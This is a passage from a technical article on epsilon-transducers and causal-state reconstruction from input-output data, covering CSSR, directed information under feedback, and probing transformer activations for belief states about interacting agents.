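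What the smaller models lose is information about actions that the controller never takes. Imagine a different environment in which a third consecutive hold always flips the hidden bit. This controller never holds three times in a row, so the joint process and the restricted model would be exactly the same as before. Yet the environment channel would be different, and a new controller that held for longer would meet the difference at once. A compact model that predicts an existing agent's experience perfectly may therefore be useless for choosing a different way to act. (Estimating the environment from records of such a loop can introduce further errors.)

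### Predicting behaviour without attributing goals or beliefs

The agent channel neither supports nor contradicts the claim that the controller wants to confirm a 1 before it moves on. The same three modes would fit a program trained with a reward for reading 1s, a program trained to imitate that one, or a circuit that never learned. Someone who knows the modes can predict the controller's response to any sequence of readings without knowing which of these it is. Baltieri and colleagues mention theories of control that also weight future observations by desirability. Such weights would have to come from outside the ε-transducer, which contains no reward function or preferences.

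The probabilities in the joint model are the beliefs of an ideal observer who knows the rules and has seen the whole record. After a reset, the controller enters mode β whether it has read a 0 or a 1. Its mode therefore does not distinguish p = 0.1 from p = 0.9, although these are separate states in the joint model, and it would be a mistake to attribute either belief to the controller. Trained neural networks have much richer internal states, and it is an empirical question which of these distinctions a network encodes.

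### Composing channels and taking them apart

Barnett and Crutchfield had promised a sequel on how channels combine. Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *From monoliths to modules*, now supply much of this theory for networks in which signals travel only forwards. Suppose one transducer turns input x into output y, and another turns x and y together into output z. If their current states are r and s, the combined transducer has state (r, s), and its transition probabilities are products:

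P(y, z, r′, s′ | x, r, s) = P(y, r′ | x, r) × P(z, s′ | x, y, s).

They illustrate this with an agent that moves around a three-by-three grid. One transducer tracks the agent's horizontal position and another its vertical position. Each needs three states, and together they cover all nine squares. A third transducer reads the position and outputs a reward.

Boyd and colleagues state that combining two ε-transducers gives the ε-transducer of the whole. If each component must predict correctly for every possible input, as in Barnett and Crutchfield's definition, this also requires that the first channel can produce the signals that tell the second channel's states apart. Suppose the first channel always outputs y = 0, and the second channel's output z is the previous x when y = 1 and 0 otherwise. The second channel on its own needs two states to remember the previous x. In the combination,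 y is never 1, so z is always 0 and one state is enough, but the product still has two. Similarly, in the reset-and-hold example, a single hold in mode α would tell the possible values of p apart, but the controller always resets in that mode.

To take a large system apart, Boyd and colleagues test which signals could be outputs of a transducer driven by the others. Their test for the case where only inputs and outputs are visible is a quantity they call acausality:

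Σ_t I(outputs before t ; inputs from t on | inputs before t).

Here *I* is the information that past outputs share with future inputs beyond what past inputs reveal. If *I* is zero, some transducer can produce the outputs from the inputs. The procedure removes the smallest set of signals that passes this test as an output, then repeats the test on the remaining signals. When the normally hidden states can also be observed, a related measure includes them.

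In a thought experiment about a Mars rover, the version of the method with hidden states first separates the camera images, which depend on the motor commands only through the rover's position. Battery voltage and internal temperature must stay together, because temperature affects the battery's efficiency and the heater needs battery power. The weather, which the rover's commands don't affect, forms another module. The result may not be unique, because several sets of signals can tie for smallest. Boyd and colleagues haven't yet tried the method on trained models or real data, and calculating the measures requires probabilities over long histories.

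Boyd and colleagues restrict the method to networks without feedback, and the reset-and-hold system shows why the acausality test needs this restriction. Just after the controller's first hold, the latest reading determines whether it will hold again, so past observations give 1 bit of information about the next action beyond what past actions give. The acausality from actions to observations is therefore positive, although the environment never responds to an action before it happens. In the opposite direction, the acausality is zero if the controller starts in a known mode, because the readings then determine all its actions. Someone applying the test would conclude that the readings are an input that drives the controller, and would miss the controller's influence on the readings. Boyd and colleagues leave to future work networks with feedback, which include the pair of cross-coupled ε-transducers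 that Barnett and Crutchfield proposed.

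## Recovering a channel from data and from trained networks

Researchers often have only a finite record of inputs and outputs, and must estimate the causal states from it. Some methods for doing this descend from CSSR (Causal State Splitting Reconstruction), an algorithm for sequences without inputs that Cosma Shalizi, Kristina Shalizi and James Crutchfield published in 2002. According to its homepage, *CSSR*, the algorithm infers both the structure and the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, in which unseen states emit the observed symbols, and converges on the optimal model under certain conditions. Conventional algorithms only adjust the probabilities in a structure that the user has fixed. David Darmon's Python program transCSSR applies the CSSR approach to channels.

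### Grouping and splitting histories

The procedure starts with a single group, which amounts to ignoring the past. It then goes through histories of one input-output pair, two pairs and so on, up to a maximum length L, counting how often each output followed each current input after each history. A statistical test compares these frequencies with those of the existing groups. A history joins a group if the test finds no significant difference between them, and starts a new group if it differs significantly from every existing one.

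For the Odd NOT Channel with fair coin flips as input, the procedure finds two groups of histories at length one and no additional groups at longer lengths, because the last input-output pair determines whether the channel copies or flips its next input.

Two histories can lead to the same next output and still belong to different states. Griffin, Brooks and Schwier (2008), in *Determining A Purely Symbolic Transfer Function from Symbol Streams*, extended CSSR to input-output data and tried it on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Player 1, whose moves were the input, played at random. Player 2, whose moves were the output, played Tit-for-Two-Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. Player 2 cooperates next whether player 1 has just cooperated or has defected only in the last round. After one more defection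 by player 1, however, player 2 defects in the second case but not in the first.

A final step corrects this by enforcing unifilarity. It appends each possible pair to all the histories in a group and splits the group if the resulting histories belong to different groups. It repeats this until no group needs splitting. For Tit-for-Two-Tats, that gives three states: no recent defection, one, and two or more. Griffin and colleagues recovered these states from 25 rounds of play. They got the same machine when they allowed longer histories than necessary, but not when the delay they set between input and output was off by one step.

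The probabilities in their machine, such as 0.4545 and 0.5454 for the two moves out of the first state, are the frequencies of player 1's random moves. An ε-transducer would instead have the probabilities of player 2's moves given the input, which are all 1.

### The cost of long histories and rare inputs

With binary inputs and outputs, each step has four possible input-output pairs, so there are 4^L possible histories of length L. A record of 100,000 steps averages about 98 examples of each history at length 5, but fewer than 0.1 at length 10. The number of statistical tests also grows. If 1,024 histories each face one test at the 5% level, about 50 will fail by chance, which may add false states to the reconstructed model.

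A short maximum length has a drawback too, because it can leave a predictor unsure of the channel's state. In the Odd Random Channel, a predictor can't tell from an unbroken run of (1,1) pairs whether the count of 1s is even or odd. With fair coin flips as input, a run of six such pairs has probability 1/512, so a predictor limited to six pairs will be unsure of the state about 0.2% of the time. Darmon distributes simulated records of this channel with transCSSR, along with records of the Delay and Z Channels.

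Rare inputs are harder because even a long record may contain few examples of them. Suppose an input has arrived 20 times in a given state and has always produced the same output. At the 95% confidence level, the probability of a different output could still be nearly 14%. If the input has never arrived in that state, the record contains no information about that transition.

As an alternative, Barnett and Crutchfield proposed using Bayesian Structural Inference, a method for ε-machines that assigns each candidate machine a probability given the data, even when the record is fairly short. They expected it to extend readily to ε-transducers and left the implementation to a sequel. Unifilarity makes the calculation manageable because, once one assumes a starting state, the record determines every later state and one only has to count transitions. The method also shows which transitions the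 data don't cover, since the estimate for an untried transition stays at its prior distribution.

But someone has to list the candidates first. Even deterministic binary channels have 256 transition tables with two states, 46,656 with three and almost 17 million with four, if tables that differ only in the names of their states are counted separately.

### A coin that seems to foresee its inputs

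Feedback creates a different problem, which more data won't solve. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, give a very simple example. A channel outputs a fair coin flip at every step, whatever its input, and an agent feeds each output back as the next input. A record might look like this:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
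| Output | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose an agent copies each output of the channel into the next input, and an analyst estimates the channel by conditioning on the whole input record. If the input at step 4 is 0, the output at step 3 must have been 0. Every output except the last becomes certain in this way, so the copying makes the channel's outputs appear to depend on future inputs.

The remedy is to condition step by step, using only the past and the current input:

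P(y_t | x₁ … x_t, y₁ … y_{t−1}) = 1/2.

Multiplying these probabilities over the five steps gives every output sequence a probability of 1/32, as it should for five coin flips. Conditioning on the whole input record instead gives the observed sequence a probability of 1/2.

This works because the chain rule of probability separates the two participants:

P(all inputs and outputs) = ∏ P(x_t | earlier pairs) × ∏ P(y_t | earlier pairs, x_t).

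The first product describes how the agent chooses inputs and the second how the channel responds. The definition of the ε-transducer conditions on future inputs, but it treats them as supplied from outside, which isn't true of inputs recorded in a loop. The counting procedure described earlier avoids this problem because it uses only the current input and earlier pairs.

James Massey built the same distinction into a measure of information in 1990. His directed information from inputs to outputs is

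I(X → Y) = Σ_t I(x₁ … x_t ; y_t | y₁ … y_{t−1}).

Each term measures how much the inputs so far improve the prediction of the current output, beyond what earlier outputs already provide. In the coin example every term is zero, but the ordinary mutual information between the two five-step records is 4 bits, all of which comes from the agent's copying. Permuter (2008), in *Finite State Channels With and Without Feedback via Directed Information*, uses the same comparison to test whether messages influence an agent's actions. Under this test, messages have no influence if adding those received so far does not change the prediction made from past actions.

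But step-by-step conditioning can't fill gaps in the record. In the copying loop, the input always equals the previous output, so the record doesn't show what the channel would do if they differed.

Griffin and colleagues require the input to be random and independent of the output throughout. This is more than the coin example needs, but it also protects against hidden common causes. If an unrecorded coin determined both the input and the output, the channel would seem to copy its input even if changing the input had no effect.

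A successful separation does not show that two agents produced the data. Ehrlich and colleagues use the chain rule to prove that any joint process can arise from two transducers in a feedback loop. How useful this description is depends on how simple the two transducers are.

### Behaviour and activations

Barnett and Crutchfield pointed out that recurrent neural networks, which carry an internal state from step to step, are channels with memory. They added that these networks were hard to train and that researchers rarely measured the structure a successfully trained network had captured.

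A network may match a known model's input-output behaviour even if its activations (the numbers it computes internally) don't encode that model's states. For example, a predictor of the Even Process that uses only the last ten symbols can determine whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd unless all ten symbols are 1s, which happens 1/32 of the time. It therefore predicts as well as the ε-machine about 97% of the time, without carrying the machine's state from one step to the next. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) addresses this possibility for large language models by comparing both their predictions and their activations with those of models that use only a fixed number of recent symbols.

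*Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (Amy Zhang et al., 2019) was an early attempt to extract causal states from networks and use them in reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues trained recurrent networks to predict observations from past actions and observations. They then compressed the networks' internal states into approximate causal states, and agents learned to act from these states. The results showed that the learned states were useful for control, but not that they matched a known ε-transducer.

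In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues made a direct comparison for passive processes. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, to predict the next symbol emitted by hidden Markov models they had chosen. One of these models, Mess3, has three hidden states, so an observer's belief state is a point in a triangle. The possible belief states form a fractal. Shai and colleagues found a linear image of this fractal in the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to.

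Researchers look for such an image by fitting a probe. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, describe one that multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant, both chosen so that the result matches the correct belief states as closely as possible. They fit it to every sequence the process can generate within the network's context window, giving likelier sequences more weight.

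*Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) explains that predictions are linear in the belief state, which is a reason to expect a linear code. In the reset-and-hold environment, for example, the probability of reading a 1 after a hold was 0.1 + 0.8p, so a network that stores p can compute this prediction with one multiplication and one addition. The argument assumes that the network stores the belief state, which must be tested by experiment.

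In the follow-up paper *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how transformers compute and arrange these states. They interpret attention, which combines information from different positions in a sequence, as moving information within the space of beliefs until the final pattern emerges. They also report that recurrent networks contain the same pattern in linear form.

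In 2026, Shai and colleagues studied processes made of several parts. A belief about five independent three-state parts takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers if one lists every combination of states, but only 5 × 2 = 10 if one tracks each part separately. They found that transformers tracked the parts separately, even in some cases where one part depended on another.

### Transformers that watch two transducers interact

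Ehrlich and colleagues extended these tests to channels in a feedback loop. They connected two known transducers so that each one's output was the other's input. One was a version of Mess3 and the other had two hidden states, and the probabilities in both depended on the incoming symbol. A four-layer transformer outside the loop then learned to predict both sides of the exchange, in sequences of eight input-output pairs.

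In this setting, an ideal observer can keep separate beliefs about the two agents. If their hidden states start out independent, they remain independent given the record, because every symbol that passes between them is visible. The observer then needs 5 numbers instead of the 11 required to track every combination of hidden states. These beliefs are over the hidden states of transducers that aren't unifilar. The beliefs correspond to the states of an ε-transducer as long as the original description has no redundant states.

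The networks' predictions were very close to the best possible. On sequences that Ehrlich and colleagues had held back, linear probes recovered the beliefs about both agents, explaining at least 99.2% of their variance. Probes can score well even without training. When the researchers swapped the agents' roles, probes on the untrained network explained at least 83%, probably because eight-step sequences are short and even random activations preserve much of the recent input. The effect of training is clearer in the remaining error, which fell by a factor of 40 to 280.

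A probe can also find information that a network doesn't use. To check for this, Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the encoded belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence and left the belief about the other agent alone. The swap moved the network's prediction about 98% of the way to the one Bayes' rule gives for the new pair of beliefs. This result depended on finding the directions in which the activations vary with the beliefs. Changing the activations along the directions that a probe reads sometimes had little effect on the output.

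The test failed in loops that included the simple nonunifilar source, which has the same causal states as the Simple Nonunifilar Channel. In one arrangement, changing the belief about its partner moved the prediction away from the target, giving a score of −41%. An edit that avoided disturbing the other belief raised the score only to 14%. Ehrlich and colleagues have no explanation yet.

They also tested whether the separate form holds with more agents, using rings of two to five agents that passed symbols around. With three or more, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in the residual stream was within one of the number needed for separate beliefs. Combined beliefs would have needed 19 dimensions for three agents, 52 for four and 124 for five. The residual stream had only 120 dimensions, so the result for five agents could reflect a lack of space. The combined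 form would have fit easily for three agents, but the networks still didn't use it.

Hiding one side of the exchange has the opposite effect. With another pair of agents, an ideal observer who sees all the symbols needs about 8 dimensions, but one who sees only one agent's symbols needs about 22, because the two beliefs no longer separate. The trained networks used 16 on average with the full record, about twice as many as necessary, and 27 or 28 with half of it. Those with half the record used more than those with the full record in all ten comparisons. Leaving the inputs out of a record may therefore make a system harder to model, even though there is less to predict.
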